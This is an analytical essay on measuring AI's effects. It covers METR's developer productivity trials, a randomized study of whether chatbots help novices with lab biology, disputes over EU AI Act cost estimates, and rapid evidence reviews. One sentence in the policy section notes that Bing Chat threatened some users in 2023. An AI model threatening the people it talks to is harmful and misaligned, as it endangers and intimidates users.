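M is the factor by which a researcher's code output rises, and U is the factor by which their research output rises if AI helps only with coding. β is the share of working time that coding took before AI. Anthropic reported that its contributors added 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, so M is 8. If coding used to take half their time (β = 0.5), U is √8, or about 2.8. AI progress would speed up by less than research output, because it also depends on computing power. Kwa uses a rough exponent of 0.55 from Ryan Greenblatt to estimate that progress would be about 1.8 times as fast.

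The answer is only as accurate as the value of M. AI may use more lines of code to do the same job, and staff may be generating code they barely need. An experiment can avoid both problems by timing people on tasks chosen in advance.

### Sixteen developers and a coin toss

Early experiments supported the claim. *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023) reported a 56% speed-up from GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code, when programmers had to write a web server as quickly as possible. But Becker, Rush and colleagues argue in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) that a basic web server is unlike most software work and probably resembles much of the code that AI models train on. Their team at METR therefore ran a trial with real work.

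They recruited people who regularly contributed to large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. Fifty-one developers filled in a form, the researchers chose about 20, and 16 took part after several dropped out. On average, these 16 had worked on their project for five years, and the projects had 1.1 million lines of code. METR paid them $150 an hour. Each task then went through four steps:

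1. The developer picked a real task from their own project, such as fixing a bug, and predicted how long it would take with AI and without it.
2. A simulated coin toss decided whether the developer could use AI.
3. The developer did the work, usually while recording their screen. When the coin toss allowed AI, they could use any tool or none, and most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.
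4. Another developer usually reviewed the code. The first developer made any changes the reviewer asked for and reported the total working time.

If developers had defined their tasks after the coin toss, those with AI could have looked more productive just by splitting one job into several.

The developers finished 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. The tasks with AI allowed took 34% longer on average, but by chance they were slightly harder, judging by the developers' predictions. Adjusting for this reduced the difference to 19%, with a confidence interval (the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data) from 2% to 39%. Twenty-five early tasks were randomly assigned by a different method, and excluding them gives a difference of 20%.

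For a task that would take 100 minutes without AI, the developers predicted an average of 76 minutes with AI. In the trial, it took an estimated 119 minutes with AI. After finishing, the developers still believed AI had reduced the time to about 80 minutes. Experts in economics and machine learning had expected about 61 or 62 minutes.

METR collected the data between February and June 2025 and published the paper in July. The developers' pay came to roughly $74,000 for about 490 hours of work on the tasks, plus less than $12,000 for calls, training and paperwork. These figures exclude staff time, which included watching 143 hours of screen recordings and labelling what the developers were doing, to within about ten seconds.

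### What the slowdown did and did not show

The trial gave a fairly clear answer to a narrow version of the claim. For these developers, doing these tasks with the tools of early 2025, the confidence interval excludes even a small time saving. The trial also showed that people can use a tool for many hours and still be wrong about whether it saves them time, which is a serious problem for any survey that asks them.

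Becker and colleagues found that AI slowed down developers working on large projects they knew well, which doesn't show that it slows programmers down in general. A developer who has spent five years on a project already knows most of what an AI tool would have to find out, and the study found evidence that both this familiarity and the size of the projects contributed to the slowdown. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent time checking and correcting its work. AI didn't slow them down on tasks where they expected the biggest savings. The researchers also thought that better models might reverse the result, even for the same people and projects.

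The trial is weaker evidence about AI companies, whose staff may work on newer code with better tools. When METR recruited projects, it listed relevance to AI research as desirable but not required. The developers also timed themselves and knew when they were using AI, although the slowdown persisted under several other measures and analyses.

### When developers won't work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and more developers. In February 2026, *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reported that the trial's results were unreliable. The trial had 57 developers, including 10 from the first one, and more than 800 tasks. The returning developers took 18% less time when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15%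 less to 9% more. Neither result rules out AI having no effect.

According to METR (2026), the main problem was that more developers now refused to take part because they would have to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made recruitment harder. Of the developers who did take part, 30–50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 without it. Another never completed any of the tasks that were randomly assigned to be done without AI.

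This kind of selection can hide most of an effect. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would take an hour each without AI. With AI, seven would take 54 minutes each and the other three would take 12 minutes each. AI would cut the total from 10 hours to 6.9, a saving of 31%. If the developer leaves out the three tasks on which AI helps most, the trial will measure a saving of only 10%.

METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably too low. It believes AI was helping developers more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but considers the trial very weak evidence of how much more. An outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, found speed-ups of 5% to 25% depending on the context. It also found a 20% speed-up overall in a scenario that deliberately assumed large effects among the missing tasks and developers, but this figure was not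 meant as a best guess.

The trial was losing the developers who use AI most heavily, who are probably the most informative for a forecast of AI research. Some participants also ran several AI agents at once or did other work while an agent was busy, so they could no longer say how long a task had taken.

### The answer depends on what researchers count

Researchers can avoid these refusals by observing people who decide for themselves when to use AI. But without random assignment, the people they compare may differ in ways other than their AI use.

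*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed code change that a colleague usually reviews. By April 2026 the average active developer was writing 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025.

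That figure includes the effect of everything else that changed at the company over the year. He and colleagues got their main estimate, a gain of 1.46 times, by comparing developers only with others at the company in the same month. Two other methods put the average effect of adopting AI at only about 14% and 18%, and neither estimate was statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues think these methods understate a gain that grows with practice. But they treat their estimates as an upper bound for the industry, because the company paid for unlimited use of AI tools and had many new projects. The gain was about 44% in projects started since 2022 but only 12%, and not statistically significant, in older ones. That fits METR's finding that AI helped little in large, mature projects.

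Counting pull requests also misses the effect on reviewers. Each reviewer had about twice as many to handle, and the share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The company did not have to undo a larger share of its changes afterwards, but that share is a crude measure of quality.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured output at several stages of production. They used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where people store and share code. They matched each person who adopted AI tools with a similarly active user from the same week a year earlier. These are the combined effects of tools that complete code, agents that work alongside the developer and agents that work alone:

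| What Demirer and colleagues counted | Level after adoption, as a multiple |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (versions packaged for users) | 1.3 |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180%, while releases rose by 30%, so an enthusiast and a sceptic could each cite an accurate figure. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the work people still do after the code is written, such as reviewing it and preparing a release. They also found more new apps across four app marketplaces, but no increase in total use of new apps during their first three months.

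Fiona Chen and James Stratton of Harvard found a similar pattern in data from over 700 companies, according to UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases*. After companies introduced AI agents, developers wrote 30% more code and submitted 23% more pull requests, but the amount of completed software did not rise by a statistically significant amount. The average review time rose from about 7 days to 10.5, according to TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code*. The increases in code were far smaller than those Demirer and colleagues found, perhaps partly because Chen and Stratton measured whole companies, including people who hardly used the agents.

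Asking developers for one overall figure doesn't remove the ambiguity. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April. The median reported increase in speed from using AI was 3x, but the median reported increase in the value of their work was only 1.4x to 2x, depending on the question's wording. One likely reason is that people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped, such as building an interactive dashboard their project doesn't really need. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value, possibly because they knew about the 2025 trial.

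Two forecasters can use the same model and data and still reach very different forecasts of AI progress if they choose different measures of output. With coding at half of research time and computing power held constant, a 17.3-fold increase in lines of code implies AI progress 2.2 times as fast under Kwa's method. The increase in commits implies progress 1.3 times as fast, and the main estimate from He and colleagues implies 1.1 times. Releases would be the wrong measure to put into the formula, because they already reflect the human work that slows things down. These figures are not forecasts for any AI company, since most of the developers were doing ordinary software work.

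### How quickly the result went out of date

METR published its first trial within about a month of collecting the last data, which is very fast for a randomized trial, but new models soon overtook it. He et al. list three Anthropic releases during their study: Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, Opus 4.5 in November and Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Sonnet 4.5 came out about two months after METR's paper. METR's second trial began before Sonnet 4.5 was released, and its results came out in the same month as Opus 4.6.

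If a trial takes six months and a new model comes out every two or three months, the trial's earliest data will be two or three models out of date on publication. Academic journals can add much more delay. A 2026 paper in *Science*, described in Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users*, estimated that AI was helping to write about a third of new software functions in the United States by the end of 2024. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI's share of pull requests rose from near zero to about 90% between 2024 and April 2026. The two figures measure different things, but a reader who took the *Science* estimate as current would probably be badly misled.

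Some findings remain useful after the headline number is out of date. By February 2026 METR no longer thought that a 19% slowdown described current tools, but it still used the developers' mistaken beliefs as a reason to distrust its new survey. That lesson may also become less useful with time, because Kwa attributes part of the mistake to inexperience with AI. The gap between writing code and releasing software has lasted through several generations of tools. Code-completion tools raised lines of code by 228% and releases by 10%, while agents working alongside developers raised lines of code by 741% and releases by 20%. A forecaster can rely on this pattern more than on any single percentage, at least until AI also takes over much of the reviewing.

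How much the delay matters also depends on the decision. A funder deciding in August 2025 whether to trust developers' reports of large speed-ups could have used METR's result with confidence. A government that wanted to know in 2026 how fast AI companies were moving could not have relied on it, because the models had changed and METR had studied different people.

### Designs that age better

Repeating a measurement with the same protocol can reveal a trend even if each measurement is biased. In METR's survey, the median respondent estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. If people overstated both figures by the same proportion, the rise of about 50% would still be correct. METR wants to survey the same participants again, which would also test their prediction of 2.5 for March 2027. METR paid about 70% of the respondents an average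 of $200. The total, roughly $49,000, was about two-thirds of what the developers in the first trial earned for their tasks. The survey also reached many more people, but only about 2% of those METR emailed responded.

This works only if the bias stays roughly constant. METR's two trials used almost the same protocol, but developers in the second were much less willing to give up AI. Part of the change from 19% slower to 18% faster could therefore come from differences in who took part and which tasks they submitted. METR also expects trials without AI to become more expensive, because tasks that people now do with AI take much longer by hand.

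A newer design doesn't require anyone to work without AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly gave each participant either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours to make the same program for training AI models run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. When the next model comes out, researchers can compare it with Fable 5 and multiply the results. If people worked 1.5 times as fast with the new model as with Fable 5, they would work about 2.7 times as fast as with Opus 4.6.

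Such a chain of comparisons includes no baseline measured without AI, so it can't show the total speed-up. It also depends on a single task, which may suit one model unusually well. Participants may eventually make the program nearly as fast as it can be, and better models will then appear to add nothing.

Continuous records of people's work show changes that a short trial misses. At the company that He and colleagues studied, developers wrote about 12% more pull requests when they started using AI, but about 50% more after three months and twice as many after nine. A trial of a few weeks would have caught mainly the initial jump. But the records couldn't show how much each new model contributed, because developers were using AI more every month anyway. When He and colleagues tested an invented release date in August 2025, it seemed to have as large an effect as the real releases.

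A funder could combine these designs by paying a team to keep a fixed task and a list of willing developers ready for the next model. Paying forty developers $150 an hour for eight hours, with half using each of two models, would cost $48,000. A pilot can estimate how much developers' results vary, and therefore whether forty are enough. Because the developers would already be recruited, the team could probably report within three weeks of a model's release.

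## Do studies commissioned for AI policy disputes settle them?

An AI company worried about misuse, or a government drafting a law, may want a study because people disagree about what it should do. Two such disputes are about whether language models help beginners with dangerous biology and how much the EU's AI Act will cost companies. Both have produced careful research, and in both, many readers already strongly preferred one answer.

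### Do language models help beginners with dangerous biology?

The fear is that someone with no training could use a chatbot to learn laboratory skills normally taught by a mentor, then use those skills to do harm. The best models already outperform experts on several written biology tests, but a good score doesn't show that a model can help a beginner complete weeks of practical work.

Early studies with human participants mostly didn't test practical work either. In 2024 the research institute RAND published *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, and OpenAI published *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) classes both among studies that largely gave people written tasks in planning or finding information. The few experiments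 in real laboratories were short or had no more than ten participants.

Hong and colleagues ran a much larger one. They paid 153 people, mostly undergraduates with almost no laboratory experience, to spend up to eight weeks on five tasks that together imitate making a virus, using one that causes no disease. Half, chosen at random, could use the internet but no AI. The other half could also use the leading models of mid-2025 from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety filters that screen for dangerous requests. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

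The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI companies, funded the study together with two charitable funders, Sentinel Bio and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation. The Forum and Sentinel Bio each had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication, but the funders had no authority over the design. Hong and colleagues also registered their main outcome in advance, which makes it harder to pick a convenient result afterwards. The sessions ran from 26 June to 22 August 2025, and the paper came out on 18 February 2026, nearly eight months after the first session.

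Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, which was the main outcome, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). Most of the other results favoured AI, but not by much. In one core task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance (p = .059). The researchers also divided the work into 22 steps, and a larger share of the AI group succeeded at 21 of them.

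After seeing these results, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely. Under the model, there is a 95% probability that the true figure is between 0.74 and 2.62 (the 95% credible interval). This analysis was not part of the original plan, so it is weaker evidence than the main outcome would have been if more people had finished.

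Someone who thinks the danger is exaggerated can therefore cite 5.2% against 6.6%, while someone who is worried can cite 21 steps out of 22. Between the second week and the eighth, participants with AI came to think it helped them less, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model.

### What the trial could have detected

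Hong and colleagues found no effect on the main outcome, which is different from finding that AI has no effect. How different depends on the trial's power, meaning its chance of producing a statistically significant result if there is a real effect of a given size. Researchers usually want at least 80%. For two groups of equal size, the number of people needed in each is roughly:

n = (z_α + z_β)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

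Here p₁ and p₂ are the true success rates without and with AI. Hong and colleagues chose a one-sided test at the 5% level, which looks only for an improvement, so z_α is 1.645. For 80% power, z_β is 0.842. If the rate without AI is 6.6% and the rate with AI is 20%, then:

n = 6.18 × (0.062 + 0.160) / 0.018 ≈ 76

The actual groups were that size, so the trial could reliably detect a rise from 6.6% to 20% but not a much smaller one. The formula slightly overstates the trial's ability to detect an effect when so few people succeed. With the exact test that Hong and colleagues used, AI would have had to raise the completion rate to about 22%, more than triple the rate without it, for the trial to be likely to detect the difference. With a two-sided test, which also checks whether AI makes people worse, the rate would have had to reach roughly 23%.

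Hong and colleagues had expected many more participants to finish. Their pilot work suggested completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and about 75 people per group would have given them 90% power to detect that difference. Experts and superforecasters in a companion study predicted 12% and 27%, so they too underestimated how hard the tasks were. The researchers calculated that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

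The main result is correspondingly uncertain, and the completion rate with AI could plausibly be anything from about a quarter of the rate without it to 2.6 times as high. A new trial would need about 250 people in each group to reliably detect a doubling from 6.6% to 13.2%, over three times as many as this trial had. If AI really makes completion 1.4 times as likely, a trial would need about 1,300 people in each group to show it. It would be cheaper to use an outcome that more beginners reach, such as how many steps they complete.

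The trial is good evidence against the strongest claim, that anyone with a mid-2025 chatbot could do this work. Most people with AI failed, even though they were given a stocked laboratory and materials. The trial is weak evidence against AI doubling the success rate, which could still matter if many people tried. Hong and colleagues suspect that some participants didn't know how to use the models well. They had four hours of training, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture to a model. But people who used the models more did no better at the one task where the researchers checked.

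Like the productivity trials, this one was soon out of date. Participants got access to GPT-5 after six of the eight weeks, and to Claude Opus 4.1 four days before the end. By the time the paper came out, OpenAI had published a safety document for GPT-5.3-Codex and Anthropic one for Claude Opus 4.6. Hong and colleagues cite both when they warn that strong results on tests of knowledge may exaggerate how much models help in a real laboratory. They also warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate of what frontier models could do. The trial would not contradict a developer who announced that a newer model gives beginners substantial help. A sceptic could still reasonably ask whether the developer had tested the model with people doing practical work or only on written questions.

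### What will the EU AI Act cost?

The European Commission published its draft AI Act in April 2021. The draft places most of its duties on "high-risk" uses of AI, such as deciding who is admitted to a school. The Commission had hired CEPS, a Brussels think tank, and two consultancies, ICF and Wavestone, to estimate what those duties would cost. Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021) estimated the costs in late 2020 and completed the manuscript of their report, *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, in April 2021.

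Renda and colleagues listed the activities each of five requirements would create and estimated how long each would take, using standard tables from Germany's statistical office. They checked their figures with experts and companies at workshops. For an AI system that costs €170,000 to develop, they estimated that meeting the requirements would cost €29,277, or about 17% more. They expected this cost to be about 36% lower by 2025, because companies already do some of the work and would get faster at the rest. Assuming that 10% of AI systems would count as high-risk, they estimated that the global AI industry would pay a total of €1.6–3.3 billion in 2025.

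Three months after the draft came out, the Center for Data Innovation published far larger cost estimates. Mueller's *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years* says the law would cost European businesses €10.9 billion a year by 2025 and cut investment in AI by almost 20%. A small company might pay up to €400,000 for one high-risk product, or about 40% of its profits. In its full report, *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe* (ITIF, 2021), the Center started from the Commission's assessment and excluded costs it considered impossible to quantify, such as entrepreneurs leaving Europe. Haataja and Bryson, in *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act*, call the Center a high-profile US lobbyist, though they also criticise the Commission's own analysis.

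The people whose study Mueller had used objected in September. CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) argues that he probably multiplied the 17% by an upper estimate of all AI investment. But most of the law's duties apply only to high-risk systems, and the full 17% applies only to a company that doesn't yet meet any of the requirements.

Suppose European companies spend €10 billion on AI in a year. Applying the 17% to all of that spending gives a cost of €1.7 billion. If only a tenth of the spending is on high-risk systems, the cost is €170 million, and the 36% reduction lowers it to about €109 million. The same study can therefore support two estimates that differ by a factor of nearly 16.

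Like Mueller, DataGuidance, a service that reports on regulation, dropped the qualification, reporting in a headline that compliance would cost 17% of total AI investment. CEPS had a good case against this reading and against Mueller's claim that the law would designate more than a third of the economy, by value, as high-risk. The draft listed particular uses within those sectors. In education, for example, it covered systems that assess students or decide who gets a place, but not programs that draw up timetables.

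CEPS's complaint about small companies is weaker. Renda and colleagues had estimated that a quality management system, a set of documented procedures for keeping a product up to standard, would cost €193,000–330,000 to set up and €71,400 a year to maintain. The top of that range plus the first year's maintenance is €401,400, so "up to €400,000" is fair for the worst first year. The 40% of profits figure is more misleading, because it compares a cost that is mostly paid once with a single year's profit. A company with €1 million in annual profit would spend about 7% of it on maintenance in later years, and a company that already had such a system would avoid most of the initial cost.

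### What happened to the numbers afterwards

Even before the correction, Mueller had said that the debate depended on what fraction of AI systems would count as high-risk. He also defended counting the cost of quality management systems, according to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021). Commission staff replied that including this cost would be misleading because most companies making AI already had such systems. In December, after the correction, Barczentewicz and Mueller (2021) made a different objection to the law in *More Than Meets The AI*, arguing that its definition of AI was broad enough to regulate a great deal of ordinary software.

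The disputed figures stayed in use. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament who asked for a substitute impact assessment, repeated in *Request to review the Impact Assessment of the AI Act* (Voss, 2022) that up to 35% of the economy could be affected and that a small company could lose 40% of its profits. Four years later, the head of the industry association DIGITALEUROPE called for postponing the AI Act's deadlines. The headline of her article, *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* (Bonefeld-Dahl, 2026), uses the Center's total without citing a source. The article also gives her association's own estimate of the cost of complying with the Act, €3.3 billion a year, which equals the top of the Commission study's range.

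The figure for a small company changed as it passed from one document to the next:

| Source | Cost to a small company | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|
| Renda and colleagues, 2021 | €193,000–330,000 to set up a quality system, then €71,400 a year | Not given |
| Mueller, 2021 | Up to €400,000 | About 40% |
| Voss, 2022 | At least €400,000 | 40% |
| Bonefeld-Dahl, 2026 | €320,000–600,000 at first, then up to €150,000 a year | Up to 40% |

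Voss presented a maximum as a minimum. Bonefeld-Dahl's higher figure draws partly on a 2025 study by the German AI Association, so her range is not just copied from the old one. But all three later documents use the same 40%, although the costs behind it differ.

The original study still had weaknesses. Its estimates leave out external legal advice, which small companies buy more often than large ones, and Voss reports that companies considered its hourly wage of €32 too low. Renda and colleagues themselves called it "almost futile" to estimate one-off costs before anyone had settled the requirements and testing procedures. They also admitted nobody knew what share of AI would be high-risk. The Commission expected 5–15%, and CEPS accepted that other researchers could reasonably challenge the 10% figure.

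That share accounts for most of the gap, and a quick study could have estimated it more precisely. In about a month, an analyst could have drawn a random sample of 200 AI products on sale in Europe and asked two lawyers to classify each one independently under the draft. If the lawyers had agreed on nearly all the products and called 12% of them high-risk, Mueller's multiplication would have been hard to defend. If they had disagreed on a third of the products, the 10% assumption would have looked much less reliable, and legislators could have asked for a clearer definition of high-risk uses. A sample of existing products wouldn't show how companies would respond to the law, for instance by abandoning high-risk uses.

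The industry eventually got its delay. In July 2026 the EU moved the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. Legislators had many reasons to consider a delay, so the €31 billion figure should not be credited for it. But the figure stayed in the debate even after a prompt public correction by the people who knew the study best.

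### When asking for evidence means delay

Bonefeld-Dahl also argued that there was "no evidence of harm" to justify tight oversight of the companies she was defending. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell distrust such arguments in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025). They accept that policy needs evidence, but argue that tobacco and fossil fuel companies delayed regulation for years by insisting on more of it. They print unlabelled quotations from a 1965 hearing on tobacco, a 1990 paper against climate action and a 2024 letter against an AI bill, and invite readers to guess which is which.

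The resemblance doesn't show that the 2024 letter was wrong, since some calls for caution are justified. The better argument is that a government that acts only on existing evidence will systematically neglect some risks. Companies choose what to disclose, and Microsoft never published a report on what had gone wrong after its Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023. Some harms are also much easier to measure than others. And a disaster that has never happened leaves no data. The space shuttle Challenger had nine successful launches before the one that destroyed it.

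The opposing case starts from the harm a mistaken law can do. In 2024 Rishi Bommasani and sixteen other researchers published *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, and all seventeen helped write a 2025 article in *Science*, *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*. As Casper and colleagues quote it, the 2024 text argues that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before policymakers adopt "highly committal" policies. This is reasonable for rules that are expensive and hard to reverse. If a small company spends €330,000 on a quality system for a product that was never dangerous, neither the company nor its customers can get the money back.

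Casper and colleagues object that the article did not disclose that five of the seventeen had ties to for-profit companies. Readers should know about such ties, but the ties don't make the argument wrong. Similarly, the biology trial's industry funding is a reason to check its methods, which included blind judging and a plan registered in advance, but not to ignore its results.

The *International AI Safety Report* describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. If they act before the evidence is clear, they may impose rules that turn out to be useless or harmful, but AI may cause harm while they wait. Short timelines make waiting more dangerous because a government may not get a second chance to act, but they also leave less time to correct a bad law.

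Casper and colleagues try to escape the dilemma by separating substantive rules from process rules. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with AI systems, for example by banning a use. Process rules govern how developers go about it, for example by making them register large models, report serious incidents or let outsiders assess the risks. Uncertainty can justify postponing a ban, but it is a reason to introduce reporting duties sooner, because they produce the missing evidence. Casper and colleagues list 15 process measures. By their count, in February 2025 the EU had fully adopted nine of them, and the United States and the United Kingdom had each adopted one, a government institute for AI safety or security.

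The two camps are closer on this point than their rhetoric suggests. Bommasani and his co-authors also want a registry, evaluations, incident reports and monitoring, though Casper and colleagues complain that their proposal gives regulators no particular role in providing these. A demand for evidence can also lead to real work. Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed an AI safety bill on the grounds that the state's approach must rest on "empirical evidence and science". A group of scholars then worked with him on *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, June 2025), which covers how to govern the most advanced models.

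The cost dispute shows that process rules are a cheap way to get evidence only if they are simple or apply to few companies. Casper and colleagues consider the burden of registering a model practically negligible, and it is for a company that spends billions on AI. But the requirement to have a quality management system is also a process rule, and its cost to small companies was central to the fight over the AI Act.

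A legislator who hears someone call for more research can ask what result would change that person's mind. The investor Martin Casado, whom Casper and colleagues also quote, wants no new AI rules until people understand the marginal risk, which is the danger AI adds beyond existing technology. The biology trial measured something very close to this by comparing people who had AI and the internet with people who had only the internet. Whether its result is enough for a decision depends on the standard of proof. Suppose one company will restrict a model if a trial finds a significant increase in success, and another will restrict it unless a trial rules out a doubling. Hong and colleagues found no significant increase but did not rule out a doubling, so the first company would leave the model alone and the second would restrict it.

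Both rules are defensible, and more data of the same kind might not reconcile them for years. The companies disagree about who should have to prove their case, so they need to argue about that directly, preferably before the trial begins. If someone can't name any result they would accept, a legislator has little reason to wait eight months for the next study just to satisfy them.

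## How much accuracy is lost when research is done fast?

A legislator who can't wait eight months for a study may be able to get a quicker one, but whether that is wise depends on how much accuracy is lost. Medical researchers have measured this loss by comparing fast and slow answers to the same questions. The slow answer is usually a systematic review, in which a team tries to find every study that meets preset criteria and then combines the results. Marshall, Marshall and colleagues (2019), in *Rapid reviews may produce different results to systematic reviews*, put the average time from registering such a review to publishing it at 67 weeks.

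### What a rapid review leaves out

A rapid review answers the same kind of question as a full review, but in weeks or months, by shortening or dropping some steps. In a full review, a team normally searches several databases and the "grey literature" (reports and other work published outside journals). Two people independently decide which studies to include, and two people copy out the numbers.

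*Methods for Developing Evidence Reviews in Short Periods of Time* (Abou-Setta, Jeyaraman and colleagues, 2016), a study for the World Health Organization, examined how 29 organisations produce rapid reviews. The median time to produce one was three months. In 41% of the methods, one person chose the studies alone. Only 56% included a grey literature search, and 25% involved contacting authors or companies for missing data or comments.

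Some of the steps that rapid reviews skip would take almost no time. *Quality of conduct and reporting in rapid reviews* (Kelly, Moher and Clifford, 2016) checked 66 rapid reviews against an 11-item quality list, and the median review met four items. Only 24% met the item on setting the question and inclusion criteria in advance, and 9% listed the studies they had included and excluded. *Rapid Reviews* (Garritty, Hamel and Nussbaumer-Streit, 2026) recommends keeping such safeguards and saving time in other ways, such as asking a narrow question with at most seven main outcomes. Two people can also screen about the first 20% of the studies, and if they agree closely enough, one can screen the rest alone.

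### How often the conclusion changes

Rapid and full reviews of the same topic usually agree. Abou-Setta and colleagues found nine studies that compared them. In one, Scotland's quick decisions on new medicines matched those of the UK body NICE in 20 of 21 cases. In another, a health insurer's quick appraisals of 39 medical procedures matched NICE's full ones 90% of the time. One rapid review team found only 3 of the 44 available trials and still reached the same main conclusion.

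The clearest conflict was over whether potato peel is an effective dressing for burns. A rapid review concluded that it was, while a systematic review with the same search dates concluded that it wasn't (Tricco, Antony and colleagues, 2015, *A scoping review of rapid review methods*). Only 15% of the trials appeared in both reviews.

These comparisons may flatter rapid reviews. Agencies can choose the fast method for questions that suit it, and Abou-Setta and colleagues did not check whether both reviews in each pair had asked exactly the same question. A simulation avoids both problems. Marshall and colleagues took 2,512 reviews from Cochrane, an organisation known for its rigorous methods, and recalculated the main result of each without the studies that a given shortcut would have missed:

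| Shortcut | Same statistical verdict | Significant effect lost | Significant effect gained | Effect reversed | No usable data left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search only PubMed, a free database | 93.5% | 2.1% | 0.6% | 0% | 3.9% |
| Use only the largest trial | 81.4% | 13.7% | 3.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% |
| Ignore trials with under 100 people | 68.8% | 4.7% | 1.4% | 0% | 25.2% |
| Ignore trials over 10 years old | 62.5% | 6.4% | 1.4% | 0% | 29.8% |

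When a shortcut changes a review's conclusion, it usually makes a clear result unclear, and it very rarely turns "this works" into "this does harm". On average, the shortcuts moved the estimated effects by less than 5% in either direction. So for someone who will change course only on clear evidence, the main danger of a rapid review is that they carry on with the worse option.

Shortcuts also affect yes-or-no verdicts less than estimates of effect size. Using only the largest trial gave the same verdict in 81% of cases, but in 34% it changed the estimated odds ratio by 30% or more. That could be accurate enough for a funder who only wants to know whether a programme works, but probably not for one who has to compare its benefit with its cost.

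The simulation made the optimistic assumption that a searcher finds every relevant study in a database. Marshall and colleagues cite an analysis of 120 reviews in which MEDLINE, the main part of PubMed, contained 92.3% of the relevant articles but the reviewers' searches found only 72.6%.

*Abbreviated literature searches were viable alternatives to comprehensive searches* (Nussbaumer-Streit, Klerings and colleagues, 2018) repeated the searches for 60 Cochrane reviews using 14 shorter methods and asked the original authors whether they would still draw the same conclusion. Depending on the method, between 8% and 27% of conclusions changed, including those that only became less certain. With the better methods, about 2% were reversed (confidence interval 0% to 9%). *Abbreviated and comprehensive literature searches* (Ewald, Klerings and colleagues, 2020) recalculated the results of 47 of the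 same reviews and found that the estimates became slightly less precise but not consistently larger or smaller.

Some of these researchers help to run Cochrane's group on rapid reviews, so they may favour the method, but the simulation by Marshall and colleagues supports the same conclusion. Whether the loss is acceptable depends on the user. In a survey of guideline developers and policymakers that Marshall and colleagues cite, the median respondent would accept a wrong answer 10% of the time. The best shortcuts come close to meeting that standard, but crude ones are wrong much more often.

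### When the topic is complicated

The loss of accuracy depends at least as much on the type of question as on the shortcut. For *Combining abbreviated literature searches with single-reviewer screening*, Affengruber, Wagner and colleagues (2020) chose three Cochrane reviews that were still in progress and had three people attempt a rapid version of each. All nine rapid reviews used a short PubMed search, and each person chose the studies alone.

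In the search for studies of a drug for Hodgkin's lymphoma, all three people found all three relevant studies, after a median of about two hours of screening. In the search on the timing of hormone treatment for prostate cancer, they each found only four to six of the ten studies, but the Cochrane authors said they would have drawn the same conclusion with less certainty.

The third topic was whether giving people cash without conditions improves health in poorer countries. The rapid reviewers found 8, 9 and 10 of the 21 studies. With two of these three sets, the Cochrane authors could no longer draw a conclusion. Every study the database search missed was in the grey literature or in a journal that PubMed doesn't index. Three topics are too few to establish a rule, but a database search can miss studies for the same reason on any subject whose evidence is scattered.

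### A trial that was fast and right

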